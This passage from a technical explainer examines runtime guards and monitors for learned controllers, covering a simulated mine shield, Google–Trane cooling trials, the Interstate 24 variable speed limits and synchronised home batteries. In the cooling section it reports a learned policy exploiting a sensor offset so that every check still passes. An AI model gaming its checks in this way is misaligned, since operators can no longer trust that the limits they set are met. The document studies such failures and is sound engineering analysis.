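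The first monitor checks whether the proof covers the proposed action. The second checks whether the equipment's last movement matched the equations in the proof. As long as the equations are accurate, every state the system reaches obeys the safety rule, even during training.

Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated car that follows another. If the policy proposes closing the gap when the car could no longer avoid a collision, the first monitor removes that option. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting positions:

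| | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts. But the monitored car completed its task from fewer than 4% of the starting positions, because the proof does not cover keeping up.

Fulton and Platzer then violated the model's assumptions by occasionally shifting the car's position, and the guarded policy crashed from five starting positions. When the second monitor detects a mismatch, their method lets the policy choose any action, since the proof no longer establishes which actions are safe. An operator with a tested fallback controller would probably prefer to switch to it.

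### Shields that repair their own rules

Georgescu and colleagues respond to a failed assumption by changing the specification:

1. A checker compares events with the assumptions. When high water and methane occur together, it pauses normal operation.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. Another program tests whether any controller could still keep all the guarantees. If not, it produces a counterexample, and the first program weakens the guarantees.
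4. The software builds a new shield from the revised specification.

In the mine, the pumping rule becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs". The researchers trained each policy while the original assumptions held, then tested it in conditions where high water and methane sometimes occurred together. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Obeyed the rules in training | Obeyed them in the test | Test reward | Actions the shield changed |
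|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 | – |
| Fixed program, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 | – |
| Learned, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 | – |
| Learned, constrained training | 100% | 1% | −691 | – |
| Learned, fixed shield with one rule | 0% | 0% | −669 | 1% |
| Learned, fixed shield with both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Learned, self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 | 19% |

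The constrained policy used the adjustable penalty described in "Training objectives that lead a controller away from the rules". It had learned to follow the rules under the original conditions but did not follow them when conditions changed. The self-repairing shield followed the rules and earned much more than the fixed program that had the repaired rules from the start.

The second test was Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell twice as fast below a certain level. The self-repairing shield dropped some goals about reaching divers and never let the oxygen run out. It scored 59 on average, against 76 for a shield built in advance from the correct rules, though with five training runs each, the difference may be due to chance. Two constrained-training methods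 also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen but scored only 20 and 22.

Neither test involved real infrastructure, where water keeps rising while the software computes a repair. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated repairs can be slow for large specifications, so an operator would need a fallback until each repair is ready.

A bigger concern is who gets to change the rules. The soundness theorem guarantees that some controller can satisfy the new specification, and it allows rules only to get weaker. It would also hold for the opposite repair, which lets the pump run in methane when the water is high, so someone responsible for the mine has to decide whether risking a flood is better than risking an explosion. A series of automatic repairs could also weaken a specification gradually, much like the edited water-tank rule in the first section. Because the method produces readable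 changes, it would be safer to have it propose repairs for each rule's owner to approve, ideally before the emergency.

### Facility managers' limits in two real buildings

Most of these results come from simulation, but *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials by Google, its AI company DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane that tested guards in real facilities. A learned controller ran the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and pump flows.

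Discussions with Trane and the facility managers produced 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements. The controller applied them in this order:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the action limits.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict energy use and the measurements over the next 15 minutes.
3. Discard any combination whose average prediction, plus one standard deviation, breaks a measurement limit.
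4. Choose from the rest, usually the one with the best energy forecast.

Suppose chilled water must stay below 45°F. If the networks predict 44.8°F with a standard deviation of 0.4°F, the sum is 45.2°F, so the controller discards that combination of actions. The controller was certain to stay within the action limits, but whether it met the measurement limits depended on the quality of the predictions.

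One limit was that a chiller, the machine that cools the water, could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the controller had to check that the others could provide enough cooling for the next 24 steps, but its networks predicted only three steps ahead. The engineers therefore wrote rules for this decision by hand instead of leaving it to the networks.

The facility managers had never needed to state their limits so precisely, and some combinations of limits left the controller no permitted action. When that happened, the controller handed the plant back to the existing hand-written program, and the engineers worked with Trane to find the conflict. They also noticed that the old program took actions the limits forbade the new controller to take, and relaxed those limits. Other teams could find many such problems before a trial by checking the proposed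 limits against the old program's logs.

Trane's staff had to flip a switch before the learned controller could act. If the controller exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, the system returned control to the old program until someone flipped the switch again. The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the old program on the campus and 13% less in the other building, and it stayed within the measurement limits about as often.

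The trials also showed that a guard depends on its sensors. In some cases a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor read 45°F. This is sensible if the main sensor is right, but if that sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is too warm and every check still passes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues later ran a different learned controller in a working data centre for 2,000 hours (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It saved 14–21% of the cooling energy and broke no limits. By the arithmetic in the previous section, that record is consistent with a violation rate as high as about one every 670 hours.

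Trane Technologies bought BrainBox AI, a developer of automated building controls, in January 2025 (Trane Technologies, 2025). In September it announced a product that adjusts heating and cooling automatically and, according to the company, cuts energy costs by up to 25%. The BrainBox AI Lab developed the product, so its launch doesn't show that the controller from the Google trials is in wider use. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments still lags behind the development of algorithms.

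### Do guards make controllers too cautious?

A guard that leaves a margin for every possible error in its model may block many of the actions that make a learned controller worthwhile. It can also cause chattering, in which the policy repeatedly outputs a forbidden action, the guard corrects it each time, and the equipment jerks back and forth.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy trained behind a guard can eventually do as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules, provided the guard intervenes only when an action would leave the largest possible safe set. In their simulated robot tasks, one guard checked each proposed action by simulating it followed by a fallback. This guard allowed no violations, and the policies trained behind it earned at least as much reward as unguarded ones.

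The proof assumes a perfect guard, but calculating the safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous quantities. The proof also assumes that the equipment and its surroundings don't change, which an operator worried about drift can't assume. A guard that was just permissive enough last year may be too strict or too lax after the network changes.

Chattering is easier to fix. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a drone's policy with its guard in place and reduced the reward for each correction the guard made, in proportion to the square of the correction's size. In flight, the drone followed its path more smoothly than one whose policy was trained without the guard. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same guard in training and in service, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

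### Do guards hide a policy that is getting worse?

If a new release at the junction would set pedestrian waits of 110 seconds but the guard holds them to the 60-second limit, the measured waits look fine and nobody investigates. The bad policy becomes visible only when somebody disables the guard, or when conditions change in a way the guard's model doesn't cover. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a policy trained behind a guard may come to depend on it and do badly without it.

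The usual solution is to log both the action the policy proposed and the action the equipment carried out. The operator can then track the intervention rate, which is the share of decisions that the guard changes. "Detecting drift in service" explains how to use this rate as a warning. Retraining also requires separate records of both actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the part of the controller that estimates the value of actions should learn from the action carried out. Otherwise, it could assign a high value to a bad proposal because the guard's correction worked well.

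A low intervention rate doesn't prove that the policy is sound, though. In the mine, the shield that enforced only one rule changed 1% of actions, and the controller behind it never met the full specification. The operator therefore has to measure compliance separately from the guard, preferably with different sensors.

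## A deployed case: variable speed limits on Interstate 24

A learned controller works behind guards on Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee, and the public record of it is unusually detailed. More than 160,000 vehicles a day use the highway, and morning traffic regularly stops and starts. Along 17 miles, 67 gantries (frames that carry signs over the road) display speed limits that change with the traffic, so drivers slow down before they reach a queue. A hand-written program set the limits when the signs went live on 20 June 2023, and a learned policy replaced it on 8 March 2024. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first field deployment of its kind.

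### What the controllers observe and choose

Each gantry has its own controller, which receives five numbers every 30 seconds and then chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Two of the numbers are the traffic's speed and occupancy at the gantry's own radar sensor, where occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor. Two more are the same measurements for the next gantry upstream. The fifth is the limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen.

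The controllers set their speed limits in turn, starting at the downstream end, so that each limit can lead smoothly into the next one a driver meets. All 67 use the same policy, which lets the developers add gantries without training more policies. However, sharing one policy assumes that every gantry is alike.

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward for each gantry as

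R = 0.2 × adaptability + 0.3 × safety + 0.5 × mobility

- Adaptability is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30. Otherwise it is zero.
- Safety is positive when the limit steps down smoothly to the next one. If drivers face a drop of more than 10 mph, it is −2 for every 10 mph of the drop.
- Mobility rises with the measured traffic speed, from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 70 mph.

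Mobility has the largest weight but adds at most 0.5 to the reward. A wrong limit in a queue subtracts 2, and a 20 mph drop subtracts 1.2.

The developers had planned to use field data, but construction delays left them without any, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025). They trained the policy in a traffic simulator instead, on seven miles of four-lane highway with a busy on-ramp. Heavy traffic created a queue in the first simulated hour, and the queue cleared in the second, when there was half as much traffic. They trained it at eight gantries. Only 5% of the simulated drivers deliberately obeyed the signs, but those drivers also slowed the cars behind them. Training took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer.

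The developers then tested the policy on a simulated copy of the westbound highway, with 34 gantries. These are the results for the scenario with two bottlenecks and 5% compliance:

| | Speed variation | Longest queue (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| No variable limits | 0.43 | 4.8 |
| Hand-written program | 0.17 | 7.2 |
| Learned policy | 0.18 | 6.2 |

Both programs smoothed the traffic but made the queue longer than a fixed limit would have. The learned policy lengthened the queue less than the other program did.

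### Four rules and their guards

The safety term in the reward only discourages large drops, and the state has other rules that the reward doesn't cover. The developers therefore put four guards behind the network, in this order:

1. **Maximum step down.** The national manual on road signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between consecutive signs that warn of a slowdown. A mask removes every choice more than 10 mph above the next limit downstream.
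2. **Speed matching.** The state's traffic management centre wants limits close to the actual traffic speed, so that it can explain them to drivers. If the policy chooses 30, or chooses 70 on a crowded road, the guard substitutes the measured speed rounded up to the next 10 mph, within the step-down limit. It leaves 40, 50 and 60 alone, so a sign showing 60 above traffic at 42 mph would pass.
3. **Local maximum.** Some gantries stand where the legal limit is 55 or 65, and staff can set lower limits for roadworks. The guard takes the lower of the chosen speed and the local maximum.
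4. **No single-gantry bounce.** One gantry may not show a higher limit than both its neighbours, as in 30, 60, 50. The guard replaces the middle limit with the higher of the other two.

The table shows these steps for six hypothetical gantries, with speeds in mph. Gantry 1 is the furthest downstream, so drivers reach gantry 6 first. The system chooses the speed limit for gantry 1 first.

| Gantry | Traffic speed | Network's first choice | After mask | After speed matching | After local maximum | Posted |
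|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 38 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 47 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 57 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

At gantry 3, the mask removes 50, 60 and 70 from the available limits because gantry 2 shows 30. At gantry 4, the policy selects 30 for traffic moving at 47 mph, and speed matching raises the limit to 50. Gantry 5 would have shown 60, with 40 and 50 on either side, so the last guard lowers it to 50. From gantry 6 to gantry 1, the driver sees 40, 50, 50, 40, 30 and 55. The limit still rises and falls, but the local rule forbids only a bounce at a single gantry.

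A small change in the guard's rule can create a new bounce. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier description of the guard, in which it replaces the middle limit with the lower of the two neighbouring limits instead of the higher. Gantry 5 would then show 40, leaving gantry 4 at 50 between two 40s. A guard that makes one pass from the downstream end would not correct this, because it would already have checked gantry 4.

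The order of the steps also matters. On a clear road, gantries 1 and 2 would both choose 70, and the third guard would then cut gantry 1 to 55. Drivers would face a 15 mph drop between the two gantries, and the published sequence doesn't reapply the mask afterwards. The state's traffic software does check the final speeds before posting them. A rule about slowdowns may also not cover a permanently lower limit, and the rule's owner should settle that question in writing.

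### How often the guards intervened

Zhang and colleagues analysed 34,032,683 decisions from 8 March to 8 September 2024. The table shows the average daily share of decisions that kept the policy's output and the share that each guard changed.

| Gantries | Direction and time | Output stood | Speed matching | Local maximum | Bounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
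| | Westbound, peak | 78.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| | Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| | Eastbound, peak | 84.4% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Only those with a 70 mph maximum | Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0 | 0.3% |
| | Westbound, peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0 | 1.8% |
| | Eastbound, all day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0 | 0.3% |
| | Eastbound, peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0 | 1.8% |

Most of the interventions come from the assumption that all gantries are alike. The policy never learned that some have a lower maximum, so it chooses 70 there whenever the road is clear, and the guard corrects it every 30 seconds. This initial mismatch is harmless while the guard works. But these routine corrections could hide a change in the other interventions, so an operator should track each guard separately. "Detecting drift in service" covers alarms on such rates.

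Even at the ordinary gantries, the all-day figures mostly reflect easy decisions, because the road is clear for much of the day and 70 mph is the obvious limit. At peak hours the intervention rate rises from 1.6% to 7.0% westbound and from 2.4% to 13.5% eastbound. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, an announcement on a research community's website, cites "98% effectiveness" after 70 million decisions. That matches the best all-day figure for the ordinary gantries, and it measures how often the guards left the output unchanged, not how well the limits worked.

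Choices changed by the mask also count as the policy's own. In the example, the policy's output stood at gantries 2, 3 and 6, but without the mask the network would have chosen 60 at gantry 3. The published figures therefore don't measure how often the unmasked network would break the step-down rule on the real road. In the *MARVEL* simulations, the unmasked policy broke it between zero and two times per three-hour run on average, depending on the scenario. With 34 gantries each deciding once a minute, that is at most about one decision in 3,000. The rate may differ in real traffic, and the developers could measure it by logging what the network would choose without the mask.

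In 2024 Zhang and colleagues compared the policy's inputs in ten simulated runs with its inputs on ten real days. The simulated runs closely resembled one another, the real days varied more, and the differences between the simulated runs and the real days were larger still, so the policy has faced distribution shift since it went live. The researchers call the policy robust because the guards rarely intervened, but a speed limit can obey all four rules and still give drivers a poor warning.

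The intervention rates were at least steady. In the first seven weeks, the policy's output was left unchanged in 93.1% of westbound and 86.6% of eastbound peak-hour decisions at the ordinary gantries, almost exactly the six-month figures. If the policy had begun to choose forbidden speeds more often, whether because it was drifting or because traffic had changed, these numbers would probably have moved, unless the mask kept the change from showing up in them.

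### Sixteen releases

The developers keep five copies of the control software. Vanderbilt University runs one for development, one for testing and one that mirrors the live system. The state runs a demonstration copy and the live system itself. A new version goes through these steps:

1. Developers debug it using live traffic data.
2. It runs in the test copy for about a month, in shadow mode, while they watch the limits it would have posted.
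3. The state connects it to its traffic software and works through a checklist of expected responses.
4. The state installs it on the live system, and the Vanderbilt team watches the mirror copy for problems.

The learned policy ran in shadow mode from at least 1 January 2024 until it took over in March. By December 2024 the team had put 16 releases through the process. These included new functions and data feeds as well as changes to the speed-limit program, so not every release was a new policy. The intervention figures cover the system's first six months and aren't broken down by release.

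The public record also leaves unclear whether the policy is still learning. The Tennessee Department of Transportation describes the system as "now learning from real-world scenarios", while Zhang and colleagues describe a policy trained in simulation and mention no updates from live data. If the policy is still learning, the month of testing does not cover later versions.

### Warnings and response times

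The best evidence that the learned policy improved on the hand-written program comes from a 4.2-mile stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. Zhang and colleagues used the camera data to reconstruct trips past seven westbound gantries on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. A driver needed a warning if traffic fell below 30 mph before the next gantry, and the warning succeeded if the last gantry the driver passed showed 30. A warning was false if the driver's speed never fell to within 10 mph of that limit.

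| Program | Speed data it used | Data used to score it | Successful warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The learned policy gave more of the needed warnings than the hand-written program did, without giving more false alarms. The comparison was fair because both ran at the same time on the same traffic, although the signs never displayed the hand-written program's speed limits.

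The third row shows why an operator should check a controller with sensors other than the ones it uses. The policy seemed to miss 2% of the needed warnings when scored by its own radar, but the cameras showed that it missed 11.4%. Many of those misses came from the radar data, which average the speed across all lanes and over 90 seconds. The same policy missed only 6% when it used camera data as input.

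The researchers also marked 546 unexpected slowdowns, such as those after crashes, in radar records from January to June 2024. On average, the learned policy lowered a speed limit less than a minute after a slowdown began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the hand-written program. When the traffic centre recorded the event, it did so more than nine minutes after the start. Some staff now watch for unusual speed limits to spot crashes. One operator told the state's evaluators that they often see a problem before the police get a call.

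### Crashes and travel times

The effect on crashes is much harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs went live with the year after:

| Crashes per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a reduced limit on display | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| With the normal limit on display | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

For the earlier year, the paper calculates when the signs would have shown a reduced limit. Crashes under a reduced limit, actual or calculated, fell by 14%, while other crashes rose by 12%. The paper's headline 26% reduction appears to be the sum of these two percentages. The total number of crashes barely changed, though traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

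The learned policy controlled the signs for only the last 104 days of that year. The hand-written program therefore produced most of the 14% reduction, but the headline of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes it to the AI system.

The state's final report separates the periods and compares each with the same months in earlier years:

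| Period | Program | Primary crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Cost of crashes | Westbound travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Hand-written | 448 → 369 (−18%) | 6 → 4 | −30% | +3% |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | Hand-written, in the new software | 827 → 822 (−1%) | 14 → 17 | −18% | +2% |
| March to December 2024 | Learned | 1,528 → 1,283 (−16%) | 27 → 30 | +14% | +7% |

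Primary crashes fell by 16% under the learned policy and rear-end collisions by 23%, both much better results than in the previous period. In the first period, the falls were 18% and 17%, so it is unclear from these figures which program prevents more crashes. The westbound trip took 1.6 minutes longer, which may reflect heavier traffic as well as lower limits.

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's own figures don't support its explanation that the cost of crashes rose mainly because of serious injuries. At the dollar values it assigns to crashes, three more serious-injury crashes and one fewer fatal crash would by themselves have cut the cost by about $9 million, but the cost rose by $32 million. Either minor injuries increased sharply while total crashes fell, or there is an error somewhere.

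*Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, a separate study for the state by Gu and Han (2025), found smaller benefits from the variable limits and the lane-control signs installed with them. Secondary crashes fell by 13.8%, not 50%, and rear-end crashes fell by 14%. Peak congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, probably because the system lowers limits early and cautiously. The simulation had also produced longer queues. But travel times became more reliable in the second year, as drivers got used to the signs.

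The two evaluations also differ on value for money. The state calculates $4.98 of benefit for each dollar spent, over 15 years. Gu and Han calculate $1.13, over 10 years and with future benefits discounted more heavily. About 44% of the state's yearly crash savings come from a drop in annual fatal crashes from nine to eight, which could easily be chance.

### What the comparison leaves open

A before-and-after comparison can isolate the new system's effect only if the evaluators account for other causes of change between the two periods. On Interstate 24, the state had also lengthened ramps, built emergency pull-offs and installed lane-control signs. Part of the baseline period was in 2021, when traffic was still recovering from the pandemic. Crash records are also incomplete. Over about five months, the traffic centre's database contained only 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected.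 If the new system helps staff notice more crashes, the recorded number can rise even when the actual number falls.

To account for regional growth, the state compared Interstate 24 with two nearby highways. Relative to the annual average before the signs, crashes in the year to June 2024 rose by 13% on those highways and fell by 2% on Interstate 24. This is fairly good evidence that the whole package of improvements helped, but it can't isolate the effect of the speed limits, let alone that of the learned policy, which was introduced near the end of that year.

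The evaluators couldn't turn the system off for comparison because the state did not want to deprive drivers of its benefits. But the state could have alternated the two programs, which were already running in parallel in June 2024. Google and Trane used the same method in their cooling trials. If each program had controlled the signs in alternate weeks for a year, drivers would always have had variable limits, and the state would have a much better idea of whether the learned policy reduces crashes.

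### Status and expansion

The system was still in service when the state and university evaluations came out in July and October 2025. Federal summaries from 2026 repeat those results and add no newer crash data. One of them, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026), advises other road authorities to make sure their sensors work reliably before developing a model, which the Tennessee team had been unable to do.

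Tennessee is considering similar systems elsewhere, and Gu and Han rank Interstate 40 in Knoxville as the best candidate. All of the state's regions use the same traffic software, so installation should be fairly easy. Traffic, sensor spacing and local limits would still differ from those on Interstate 24, so the policy would need at least another month in shadow mode before it set speed limits on the new road.

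## Several controllers acting on the same network

The 67 controllers on Interstate 24 share one operator, and each receives its downstream neighbour's choice before making its own. Controllers on a power grid often belong to different households and companies and act without knowing what their neighbours have chosen. Each has a specification that covers only its own equipment, so all of them can comply while their combined effect exceeds a network limit.

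### Fifty batteries on one feeder

Home batteries that follow the electricity price tend to charge in the same cheap hour. Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, gives the resulting load as

load = other demand in that hour + number of batteries × power of each

In the German base case, the neighbourhood's highest load without batteries is 169 kW. Other demand in the cheapest hour of the night is 78 kW, and each battery charges at 4 kW. Suppose the local transformer can carry 200 kW:

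| Batteries | Load in the cheapest hour | Margin below 200 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 kW | 122 kW |
| 23 | 170 kW | 30 kW |
| 30 | 198 kW | 2 kW |
| 31 | 202 kW | −2 kW |
| 50 | 278 kW | −78 kW |

The night load exceeds the old peak when the 23rd battery is added and overloads the transformer when the 31st is added. Each battery's own specification might require it to draw at most 4 kW, be full by 6 a.m. and keep the bill low. All 50 batteries meet that specification, and a runtime guard on each one would allow every action. This specification drift happens because neighbours bought more batteries, without a change to any policy or rule.

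Training a policy for one household at a time doesn't prepare it for a network where many households follow the same policy. *PowerMarketJax* (2026) measured the effect in a simulated local market of 1,200 households. A fixed schedule of charging at midday and discharging in the evening earned a single household about €1.13 a day. Once roughly 210 to 240 households followed the same schedule, it lost them money, because their charging raised the midday price and their discharging lowered the evening one.

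### Does the price correct itself?

That price movement could also protect the feeder. If millions of batteries charge in the cheapest hour, the price in that hour rises until charging later is cheaper for some of them. The 50 batteries need about 2.2 hours to charge at full power. If they spread the same energy evenly over 5.5 hours, they draw a total of 80 kW and the feeder carries 158 kW, less than its old peak.

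In *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), Hirth simulates German households, half of them with a battery. The local peak rises by 83% if the model holds prices fixed, and falls by 6% if prices respond. All 18 earlier simulations in Hirth's review held prices fixed, and nearly all found new peaks. Those simulations probably overstate the problem of new peaks for tariffs that follow the wholesale market.

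The feedback has gaps, though. It works on a national price, so a suburb with far more batteries than average can still overload its own transformer. Hirth's simulation also assumes that electricity retailers predict the batteries' response correctly and that households follow the predicted pattern exactly. If two hours have the same price, nothing ensures that the batteries split evenly between them, and if one hour is slightly cheaper, identical batteries all move to it. Many tariffs also fix the cheap hours in advance, so the price can't respond during the night.

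Delay can also make controllers overcorrect. Belgium's grid operator publishes a price every minute to encourage companies to correct shortages and surpluses. If the grid is short by 100 MW and 300 MW of batteries respond, the shortage becomes a surplus of 200 MW, and the batteries reverse in response to the next price. Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues simulated this in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (2026), using Belgian data from 2023 and a two-minute delay. Adding 200 MW of batteries cut balancing costs by about 12.5%, but adding 450 MW or more raised them. Battery owners still made money at 450 MW, so they had no financial reason to stop.

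The minute-by-minute swings almost disappeared in the 15-minute averages that determine payments, so an operator who checks a network rule against those averages would miss the swings.

These simulated batteries followed fixed price thresholds, but learning doesn't necessarily remove the overshoot. In *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025), two market parties learned when to respond to an imbalance, and in a significant fraction of cases they settled on overreacting.

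### Evidence from homes and cars

Households on tariffs with fixed cheap hours provide good field evidence of synchronised behaviour. Rowland's *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* reports meter data from 854 British homes in one week of November 2024. About 48% had an electric car and a home charger. In those homes, demand peaked overnight, with a spike at 00:30, when one popular tariff becomes cheaper. Rowland estimates that the overnight peak would be twice the evening peak if about half of all homes had electric cars. Only about 3% of British homes had a charger at the time.

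Batteries show the same pattern. In a randomised British trial by Lopez Garcia and colleagues, which Hirth summarises, 708 homes received battery installations on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. Their demand peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above the earlier evening peak.

Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, fed charging data from 96 British homes into models of two local networks. A company's software scheduled the charging to suit each home's tariff. This created a new peak at about 1 a.m., which exceeded the evening peak once 30% of homes had electric cars, wherever on the network those homes were.

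The most informative experiment compared two remedies. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, randomly divided 202 electric cars in Alberta into three groups. One group earned a discount for charging in off-peak hours. In another, a central program scheduled the charging so that neighbouring cars took turns. The third carried on as before. Few of the cars really shared a transformer, so the researchers assigned them in groups of ten to imaginary ones with realistic limits. The table shows the average overload in kilowatt-hours per hour, before the trial and with the estimated effect added:

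| | Peak hours | Off-peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| Off-peak discount | 1.10 → 0.33 | 0.72 → 1.68 |
| Central scheduling | 1.09 → 0.37 | 0.74 → 0.59 |

The discount eliminated the evening peak but more than doubled the overload at night, so total overload over the day rose by about 10%. Central scheduling roughly halved the total, although the off-peak reduction was not statistically significant.

The field evidence for thermostats is thinner. A Cornell researcher who studied smart thermostat data told Utility Dive in 2022 that too few homes had heat pumps for synchronised heating to be a problem yet. Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013) had already explained the risk in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, writing that a sudden change to many thermostats at once brings their on-off cycles into step, so total demand swings up and down afterwards.

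Little of this evidence involves learned policies, because most of the equipment followed timers, tariffs or scheduling software. But a learned controller that is good at finding the cheapest hour would presumably find the same hour as its neighbours.

### RAND's game between generators and load aggregators

A working paper from RAND asks what happens to a grid as more of its participants adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted a model that Shengyi Wang and colleagues published in 2020. Its players are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy power for groups of consumers and choose how much load to take on. Each player's payoff is

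own benefit or cost − λ × |mismatch between supply and demand|

where λ is large, so everybody loses heavily if the two don't match. Social welfare is the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and the same penalty. When one player changes its choice, its own payoff and social welfare therefore change by the same amount. Selfish choices should help the whole grid, provided the players choose well.

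The simulation runs in rounds:

1. It disconnects some players at random, to represent communication failures.
2. It picks one player to reconsider. If that player is disconnected, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise the player draws a new action at random, with each action weighted by e^(T × payoff).

A high T makes the best action very likely but never certain. If an action's payoff times T is 5 below that of the best action, its weight is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the best action's. Over 1,000 rounds, players will occasionally choose such an action.

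Tapia and colleagues represented AI by four advantages and tested each separately. Players with AI either could consider every possible action rather than only those close to their current one, could reconsider more often, were half as likely to lose their connection, or had a higher T. The number of adopters ranged from one to twelve of each type of player (generators and aggregators), and in further cases only generators or only aggregators adopted AI. Each case had 50 runs of 1,000 rounds.

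Problems arose only when the choice of actions was wide. With a few adopters, welfare rose to nearly its best level and stayed there. As the number of adopters increased, welfare rose faster, but in more of the runs it then fell to a much worse level and didn't recover.

| | Social welfare (best possible is near 0) |
|---|---|
| A few players with a wide choice | about −15,000 |
| AI players limited to small changes, with the other three advantages | about −970,000 |
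| Runs that fell | about −4.5 million |

Tapia and colleagues give three conditions for the fall: AI players' actions are unrestricted, a significant share of players use AI, and there is some chance of clearly inefficient choices. A player with a wide choice of actions can make a huge mistake. The next player may be the wrong type to correct it, lack the capacity to do so, or make another mistake.

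Players without AI acted as a buffer because they could move only a little at a time, so their mistakes were small and others could correct them. They may also have slowed the spread of other players' mistakes, but the paper doesn't separate the two effects. Limiting everyone to small changes prevented the collapse but also lost much of the benefit, as the second row shows.

This result covers one algorithm in one game, and RAND released it without formal peer review. The model has no power lines that can overload and no blackouts, although a RAND article for general readers describes it as simulating a working power grid. It also has no learned policy, since "AI" means only a different setting in the formula. The paper is inconsistent about whether the case with the best results had three adopters of each type or six, so it gives no usable threshold.

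Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the 2020 results, in which every player had the wide choice. The original model settled at a stable level similar to the one they call a collapse, and they found the better level near zero only in their own version. They accept that the lower level may be the game's natural equilibrium. The experiment reasonably supports limiting how far one controller can move at once, but a grid operator can't use it to determine how many AI controllers are too many.

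### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, Bloomberg, 2025) describes cars that stopped mid-ride across the city.

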